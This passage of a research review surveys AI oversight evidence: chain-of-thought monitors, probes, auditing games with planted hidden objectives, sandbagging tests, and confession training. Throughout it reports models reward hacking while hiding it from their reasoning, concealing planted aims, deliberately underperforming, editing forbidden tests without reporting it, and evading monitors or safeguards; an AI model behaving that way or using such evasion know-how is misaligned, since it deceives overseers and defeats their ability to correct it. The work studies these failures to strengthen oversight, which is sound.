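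Monitors that read the chain of thought also did much better when Aether told the agent that nobody would read its scratchpad and then showed the scratchpad to the monitor. Monitors that saw actions did about the same either way. So an overseer may learn more from reasoning that a model believes is private. This advantage might not last, because later models could learn about the practice from published research, including Aether's.

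These agents and monitors are old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks were short (1,000 to 40,000 tokens). Filtering helped weaker monitors more, so the strongest current models may need it less. But agents now work for much longer, and developers have a financial reason to use cheap monitors. Aether's monitors also reviewed each run after it ended, so the results do not show how well they would block a harmful action in progress.

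### Models that compute more before each word

Model design can also change how much a monitor learns from the reasoning. An ordinary language model passes its internal state through its layers once for each token it writes, while a looped model passes it through the same layers several times. A 48-layer model with four loops has the effective depth of an ordinary 192-layer model, so it can do more computation than an ordinary 48-layer model before it writes anything down.

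Interest in this design grew after September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the media reported that Astra was a looped model, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this.

In October 2026, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested the idea on the small open Ouro models, which let researchers change the number of loops (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). They gave the models questions with and without a clue. In five of the eight tasks, the clue was the right answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the clue and relied on it.

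A model may answer correctly without needing the clue, so the study first estimates how many correct answers the clue must have caused. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the clue and p₀ the share without it. The clue accounts for at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers that the model gives with the clue. If the monitor sees reliance on the clue in a share m of those answers, the monitorability score is m / R, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time without the clue and 80% with it. R is then 0.5, and a monitor that sees reliance in 30% of the correct answers gives a score of 0.6.

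When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, to conceal the clue, its scores on three tasks fell as the loops increased:

| Task | Score at 4 loops | Score at 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The decline on these tasks also appeared when the monitor saw all the messages rather than just the chain of thought. Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in the models' accuracy did not explain the pattern, because the correlation between accuracy and monitorability was close to zero (−0.126).

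Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. Adding loops can therefore make a given model harder to monitor on some tasks, even though looped models are not always harder to monitor than comparable ordinary ones. The controlled comparison was possible in only one family of models, all much smaller than Astra, so the study is weak evidence about why Astra is hard to monitor.

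### Access without understanding

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a jury of three OpenAI models to examine how three open-weight models had analysed code for security flaws. For each task, the jury received the code, the model's full reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer.

The jurors judged whether there was a flaw, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The researchers combined their votes into a verdict of correct, partially correct or incorrect, and compared it with a human reviewer's verdict. The jury did worse on all three models than a baseline rule that called every analysis correct.

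| Model whose analyses the jury judged | Jury's accuracy | Baseline | Incorrect analyses that the jury called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 4 of 16 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0 of 8 |

In one case, a model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in C, would make a program reserve too little memory. The explanation was coherent, and the jury unanimously accepted it. Two human reviewers correctly rejected it, because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the text fits.

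An independent expert given the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the first reviewer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.56 with each other, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. The material therefore supported better judgements than the jury made.

The jury would probably score higher than 0.42 on an ordinary sample, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that a monitor had got wrong. It also did better at the simpler task of separating correct analyses from all others, with an accuracy of 0.66 for DeepSeek-14B, though its lead over the baseline could be due to chance. A jury with models from three companies reached 0.71. Li and colleagues tried to correct the jury's leniency by requiring it to quote code in support of each condition for a flaw, but it then became too strict and called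 almost nothing correct.

An overseer in this position needs a more capable monitor or a different kind of check, such as running the supposed attack to see whether it works. It would gain little from a right to more documents. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. They point out that once monitors outperform human reviewers, agreement with those reviewers will no longer prove that a monitor is good.

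In the same study, Li and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-14B factual questions and told it that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The model switched from the right answer to the expert's on 48 questions. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test as changed or unchanged, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer, because a changed answer was always the one the expert had endorsed. The test therefore gives no evidence that the reasoning helped the monitor.

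The monitor's success also did not show that the reasoning was faithful. The written reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of a selected set of cases, but seven attempts to find where the hint took effect inside the model failed. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about monitoring should state what property they tested, what the monitor saw, and which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. A university that used this model as a tutor, for example, could rely on the monitor to flag similar cases of undue deference, but could not present the written reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. Regulators could ask developers for the same statement, so that a developer could not cite a good score on one task as proof that its monitors work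 generally.

### Probes as monitors

Probes may detect information that the text leaves out, but high accuracy alone does not show that they have. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-14B as it reread its own security analyses. The probes were trained to predict whether an analysis identified a flaw, traced the flow of data and assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their AUCs were high, between 0.84 and 0.98.

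A simple classifier given only the words in the same passages did about as well as the probes. This is unsurprising, since the model was reading those words when the researchers recorded its activations. The probes also had no greater advantage over the word classifier on the model's own analyses than on a different model's. They may have recovered only information already in the text.

The researchers tested whether the model used this information by removing the part of the activations that the flaw-detecting probe relied on. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a randomly chosen part. This suggests that the information affected the verdict, but only weakly. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases.

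A fair test of a probe therefore compares it with a text classifier trained on the same examples. If the two perform equally, the overseer gains no accuracy from access to the activations, which is consistent with the information bound.

Probes may be more useful on unfamiliar cases. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks on which a monitor based on GPT-5.2 did poorly when the data differed from the available examples. Most of the tasks involved predicting a model's later actions, detecting the effect of an intervention or identifying statistical properties of a run. Probes often did better than the monitor, with or without examples in its prompt.

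But classifiers based only on word frequencies also often beat the prompted monitor, so some of the gain seems to come from training on labelled examples, which an overseer can do with the raw text alone.

A stronger argument for probes is that they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe only multiplies them by a set of weights and adds up the results. A monitor that is itself a language model must process the whole transcript again. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to place probes at the first layer of its internal monitoring system, where they can screen large amounts of activity before suspicious cases go to more resource-intensive review. A missed case at this layer matters more if later reviewers see only what the probes have flagged.

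Probes also have weaknesses. A probe learns from examples, so it may pick up some incidental feature they share. One trained on sabotage in computer code might respond to programming terms and miss a fraudulent e-mail. Activations also differ between models, so a developer must train and test its probes again for each new model it releases. And a probe outputs a number without an explanation, so its output can be a good reason to investigate but is poor evidence for a finding of misconduct.

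Probes add the most when a property influences the model's behaviour but does not appear in its text. Such cases are becoming more common as models do more reasoning without writing it down. But UK AISI concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan.

### How training can spoil the evidence

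Training a model on what a monitor finds in its chain of thought can change that chain of thought, though reading it alone does not. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to get the reward by cheating (called reward hacking), for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A model that reasons in text may write down its plan to cheat, and a developer who reads the plan will be tempted to penalise it.

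If training penalises a model for reasoning about cheating, the model can improve its score by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Training may well favour the second option because it preserves the reward from cheating. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, summarised in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained with a penalty for bad reasoning went on cheating while their reasoning looked harmless.

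Google reported a similar effect in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the reasoning was exposed to training pressure. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

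A monitor that relied on open mentions of hacking could therefore have caught at most about 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end. Worse, the drop in mentions would have looked like progress. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change.

Many researchers therefore advise developers to read the reasoning but not to train on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* more cautiously recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A developer who finds a plan to cheat can respond without penalizing the reasoning text, by repairing the test that rewarded cheating, blocking the agent's action or removing the faulty task from training.

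One objection is that training on reasoning may sometimes make models safer. Under process supervision, a developer rewards sound individual steps as well as the final answer, which could teach a model to reach its conclusions in an acceptable way. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges that future research may favour process supervision even if it makes the chain of thought harder to monitor. That would be reasonable only if the overseer had other good evidence of the model's behaviour, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the model had learned to reason better or only to write reasoning that looks better.

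The harm from a small amount of such training is also uncertain. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid the practice, which is sensible because it expects enough of this pressure to make chains of thought less reliable as evidence.

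The advice may also not be enough, because it can remove only one cause of unreliable reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work in which models learned to omit misbehaviour from their reasoning after training only on documents that described a monitor, even though nobody had penalised their reasoning.

### Less reasoning in the text

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, it was reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the reasoning was still legible and informative.

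In November, OpenAI published a study of two abilities that make models harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Measuring these abilities does not measure monitorability directly, since a model may have an ability and not use it to hide anything.

The study found that models become better at unwritten reasoning as their basic training improves. One measure of that training is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately, and models with lower perplexity were better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text generated by other models could both increase control over the written text.

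This is awkward for developers, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways they make models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their own models, as OpenAI has done. An overseer could use those figures to anticipate some of the loss of monitorability before a new model is in use.

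UK AISI's pre-release tests provide similar evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best of the models tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

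Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when the researchers told them to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In a separate test with weak simulated safeguards, recent models more often broke out without being detected by a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

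The decline has not been uniform across models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. Some of the apparent trend may therefore reflect better measurement.

Difficult tasks still make monitors somewhat harder to evade, because a model that needs to write out intermediate steps cannot easily omit them all and still succeed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a finding that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. But the next model may not need written steps for the same task, and the jump from 6 minutes to 40 suggests that fewer tasks now require them.

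A right to read the chain of thought is still valuable, but an overseer who relies on it alone will probably learn less from each new generation of models. It would be prudent to secure complete action logs and access to activations while the chain of thought is still informative enough to check them against.

### The problem with planted misbehaviour

Almost all these comparisons depend on misbehaviour that researchers requested, which can leave clues that spontaneous misbehaviour would not. Aether's agents quoted the instruction for their side task, which the researchers had written, but an agent that decided to cheat on its own would have no such instruction to quote. The openness that misled Aether's monitors, and the advantage of filtering it out, may therefore be partly products of the experiment.

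A monitor's measured performance can also depend on how researchers produce the misbehaviour. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that a former OpenAI monitor missed from under 1% to over 20% of bad runs on the same tasks, depending on how they generated those runs. A developer could therefore report an excellent result, without falsifying anything, by choosing a method that produces runs that are easy to catch. An overseer should either choose the method or ask for it along with the score.

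Researchers can avoid these problems by looking for misbehaviour that nobody planted. In UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, each task had rules on allowed methods, and the researchers did not prompt any model to cheat. A monitor read the models' reasoning and actions to find attempts to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models often did not mention cheating in their chains of thought. In some runs, though, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it.

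Evidence from spontaneous cheating is more realistic than evidence from planted side tasks, but it is harder to score. Researchers who plant a side task know how many runs are bad and can count the ones a monitor misses. With spontaneous cheating, they have no complete list of cases to compare with the monitor's findings. They can review a sample of the runs the monitor cleared, but they may overlook the same subtle cases.

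A false alarm rate that is tolerable in the laboratory can also be too high in real use. At a rate of 1%, a company whose agents complete a million honest runs a day would have to deal with 10,000 false alarms daily. The company would probably need a stricter threshold, at which the monitor would catch fewer bad runs than it did in the experiment. The ranking of the monitors could also change, since the best one at a rate of 1% may not be the best at 0.01%.

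## Experiments in which auditors with different access look for hidden flaws

A monitor reviews whatever an agent does, whereas an auditor examines the model itself, usually before release, and chooses what to ask and where to look. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor limited to queries sees only the behaviour those queries trigger. White-box access lets the auditor search for failures more systematically, study what the model computes, and retrain the model to see what changes. Access to the training data can also help explain a fault.

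Researchers have tested this position in auditing games. One team trains a model to have a flaw and conceal it. Auditors who have not been told the flaw then investigate the model with whatever access the organisers give them. The organisers know the flaw, so they can score the auditors.

### The hidden-objective game

Several later studies build on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They used a version of Claude whose hidden aim was to please its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Reward models are imperfect, so a high score does not always mean a good answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks's team planted the aim:

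1. The team trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there.
2. It trained the model to act on most of these biases but held a few back. If the model exploited those too, it had learned to seek high scores in general.
3. It trained the model to hide the aim under questioning.

The documents described one invented bias in which reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws caused by training. A model seeking high scores therefore had a reason to conceal such flaws.

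Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could use the model only through an API. All three teams with deeper access found the hidden aim, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team "a few days".

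The fourth team could observe the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it, but could not search the training data for an explanation or check whether two habits shared a cause inside the model.

The text did contain some clues. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases when Marks's team made the model write the user's next message, and 11.4% did when the team had it complete a third-person description of the assistant. In the replication, which used an open-weight Llama model, both rates fell to almost zero after the concealment training.

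The result fits what Casper and colleagues would expect, but only one team was limited to queries. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the query-only team still had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed.

### Model internals or training data?

The game cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because every successful team had both. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda recalls that only some teams could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often recognise. Marks's team had trained the autoencoder on the planted documents, so even the evidence from the model's internals depended partly on the training data.

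Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. People can play only once because they then know the answer, but agents can play repeatedly because each fresh copy starts without it. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The study describes both the interpretability tools and a search of the training data as key to winning, but does not claim that either alone would have been enough. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

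The replication gives some idea of what access to internals can contribute alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the planted documents. One of its features activated when the model exploited quite different biases, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. An auditor who noticed this might have suspected a common cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms. The researchers already knew the answer, and they did not test whether an uninformed auditor would have understood the feature.

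Access to the training data probably explains much of the auditors' success in the 2025 game. The planted documents describe the biases openly, so one good search result could reveal a large part of the answer. A model that developed a bad aim by accident might have no such document in its training data, and an auditor would then have to rely more on the model's internals and behaviour.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

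*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale, using 56 models. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. They used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool, but it could not search the training data. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

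| Extra tool | Needs access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Answering from a fixed opening, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
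| Adjusting activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed only queries. White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training. The five white-box tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

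Results varied widely by behaviour. One model was sceptical of laws on AI. The investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with either of two query-only tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts.

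These results count against the general claim that white-box tools find more than queries do. But the successful query-only tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also treats having the model write the user's side of a conversation as a black-box method, but notes that standard APIs do not normally allow it. A right to "API access" could therefore exclude some of the best tools in AuditBench. An auditor should ask for control over all the text the model receives, including the start of its reply.

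Queries also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger concealment training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Knowledge that a model will not state

White-box tools look better when the secret is a specific piece of information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model into probabilities for the next word, as the model itself does at its last layer. While one model gave hints about "smile", that word's probability rose sharply in layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

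In AuditBench, the same method helped little on any type of model. One likely reason is that a single word can express a secret word but not a tendency such as favouring certain users. Access to a model's activations may therefore help an auditor more in checking whether the model is withholding a particular fact than in looking for an unknown habit.

### Models that underperform on purpose

An auditor may also need to know whether a model is performing as well as it can. If a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at UK AISI with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests. The other three were benign, but two of them had unusual behaviors that could arouse suspicion.

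In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified only one model correctly, although guessing would get two or three right on average. They suspected all three benign models and said the only model that should be deployed was one of the two that were underperforming.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full ability on that task, which exposed the model they had cleared. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try the method on every task. Later analysis suggested that with more time they would probably have caught the other underperforming model too.

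Retraining also improved some benign models, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The method is better at showing what a model can do than whether it was deceptive. A developer choosing safeguards mainly needs to know what the model can do, but the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that deception still matters because a model that deliberately underperforms may be deceptive in other ways.

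This game supports Casper and colleagues' argument more clearly than AuditBench does. Relying on transcripts and prompts badly misled the auditors, while the more promising methods required access to the model's internals or permission to train it. The institute points out that outside evaluators often have neither. Even with deeper access, the auditors could not reach a reliable verdict.

### When queries are enough

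*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that queries work on any model regardless of its design, carry less risk than stronger forms of access, and produce results that accurately reflect how the system will behave in practice. The third advantage disappears if a model behaves differently when it is being tested, as the underperforming models did.

Queries can be very effective against a model that does not hide its flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and for two benign ones. Using this material, one researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours.

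The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and even statements of their intent, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An overseer entitled only to an audit's summary could therefore miss what the audit had found. The benign models in this game were unusually erratic, which hid the saboteurs. If the saboteurs had been compared with a normal production model, the automated scores would have been enough to identify them.

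Queries also reveal more when a model writes out its reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases in clinical questions. Query-only audits succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Such audits will probably become less effective as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Why useful tools go unused

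In AuditBench, the investigator often did not use a good tool that it had. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. The helper model made such a difference largely because it produced varied prompts without the investigator having to come up with them.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read summaries of automated test conversations, it asked about a third as many questions of its own. It found undue deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 attempts, against 17 with chat alone) but a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 against 60). Adjusting activations towards honesty caused some models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

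A correct clue can also fail to suggest the right question. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming-competition problems, which was close to the truth, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Human auditors have similar difficulties. In the UK AISI game, probes correctly flagged the underperforming model that the auditors cleared. The auditors had seen this result but did not rely on it because they could not tell whether the probes had learned to detect deception or something else. Quirks in two of the models had also caused false alarms. German company law partly addresses this problem by letting a supervisory board bring in an expert to inspect the books. Auditors with access to a model's activations similarly need specialists, and time to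 test their tools on models with known flaws.

### What planted flaws can and cannot show

The games with human auditors are too small to give reliable success rates. Anthropic's had four teams, and UK AISI's had one. AuditBench is much larger, but its main results come from one base model and one fairly weak AI investigator, and a stronger investigator might make better use of white-box tools. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor who reported ten suspected flaws, nine of them nonexistent, would leave the developer with a lot to check.

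Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small part of a model, often in interpretable ways, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But UK AISI trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it, so the auditors had no written plan to find. A model that sandbagged without such training might have to work out when to hold back, and might do so in its chain of thought.

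The experimental set-up can also reveal the hidden flaws to the auditor. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports that a check before the first run found error messages exposing the layer of code that added the planted flaws. The researchers fixed this leak in time, but a similar one elsewhere could make an auditor look more skilful than it is.

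Auditors in these games also know that there is probably something to find. This encourages them to persist, and perhaps to see flaws in harmless behaviour, as the UK AISI team did. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, saw a more extreme version when they rewarded AI auditors for worrying findings and the auditors learned to manufacture them. The researchers had to include models without planted flaws in the training to keep false alarms rare. A company that pays its auditors for each problem they report could expect manufactured findings too.

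Developers want to use audits as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing among the company's methods, and Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors looked for a hidden goal and found none, this would provide "some assurance". How much assurance depends on how often they would have found a real one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 22% of flaws, the average rate on AuditBench's hardest models, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 8%. If they find 87%, as the best tool did on the easiest models, the chance falls to about 1.5%. An auditor of a real model does not know which rate applies.

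Audits of real models have missed serious problems. After its models' security incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. The timing of access may matter as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this proposal because it is preparing to become such an evaluator.

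## Experiments on questioning the system itself

A right to question a system can give an overseer new evidence on a point it chooses, whereas a right to read covers only what the system has already written or computed. Auditing games test whether auditors can find an unknown flaw, but an overseer may have a narrower purpose, such as learning why an agent deleted a file. The overseer can ask the model to explain a past action or report its own breaches, run it again under changed conditions, or cross-examine it, perhaps with a second model arguing the other side.

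The agent has usually stopped running by the time anyone wants an explanation, so the overseer gives the transcript of the run to a copy of the model and adds the question at the end. This is possible only if somebody kept the transcript.

### Asking for an explanation

Models readily give plausible reasons for their decisions, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which those reasons did not describe what had determined the decision. To measure how accurate such explanations are, researchers need to know the true reason, for example by planting it in the model themselves.

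Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom made one kind of decision, such as which flat to buy. Each person gave five features, such as ceiling height, random weights that the training examples never stated. The researchers used 5,000 new choices to calculate the weights each model had learned. They then asked the models how heavily each feature counted, in separate conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices.

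The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions without this training, which could only guess, scored 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.75 means that they account for slightly more than half. An overseer could use such reports to form a theory about why a model rejects certain loan applicants, but would still have to test the theory against the model's decisions.

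In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a temporary internal state in models. The method records a model's activations on, for example, text in capital letters, subtracts its activations on a control text, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers a question about its own thoughts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, noticed and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. A report of an unusual state was therefore good evidence of one, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that there was none.

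Other states may go unreported altogether. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The model could be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, when questioned, it reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls.

Researchers also disagree about whether accurate reports show real access to internal states. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that models may only be detecting that something is abnormal, since they cannot reliably tell an altered internal state from an altered prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and describes one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The disagreement matters to an overseer because a system's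 explanation adds nothing to the transcript if any outside model could give the same explanation after reading it.

### Training models to confess

An overseer may care less about a model's reasons than about whether it broke a rule. Agents often do not volunteer that they have. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. To pass every test, an agent had to violate the specification or edit the test file, which its instructions forbade.

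Two Claude models never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 episodes. In 97% of the cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but it explained the conflict clearly in its final report in only 30%. This rate was 84% for Kimi K3 and zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train this honesty into a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it must list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's reward. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps whatever reward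 the cheating earned. British company law similarly bars prosecutors from using most compelled answers to an auditor against the person who gave them.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training should then favour honesty. Suppose a model faces a hard programming problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A confession that falsely denies the trick might also fool its grader half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick, and the grader can easily verify it, so admitting the trick should earn more reward on average than denying it.

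OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that could not count words reliably. The task was to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to put false word counts after its sentences. The grader became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on. The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak grader scored them, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

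OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability, averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. As worded, this figure includes runs without a breach, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its actual breaches. For example, if it broke an instruction in half of the runs, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its breaches.

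Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Confession therefore works best for misconduct that the model can recognise. An agent that enters another company's server believing the server is part of its test may have nothing to confess, though the harm to the company is the same.

The method also had trouble eliciting motives. In a later version, training made confessions more explicit on most tests but apparently less so on a test of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues regard many of these cases as borderline, but an overseer would need to know the motive to distinguish sandbagging from a lack of ability.

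Confessions work even when a model writes no chain of thought, so they may remain useful as written reasoning becomes less informative. They cannot yet replace it. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead of the chain of thought, the monitor often did worse, although confessions improved detection in some tests. The researchers also point out that a model may answer the overseer's questions honestly without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought can reveal such a problem unprompted.

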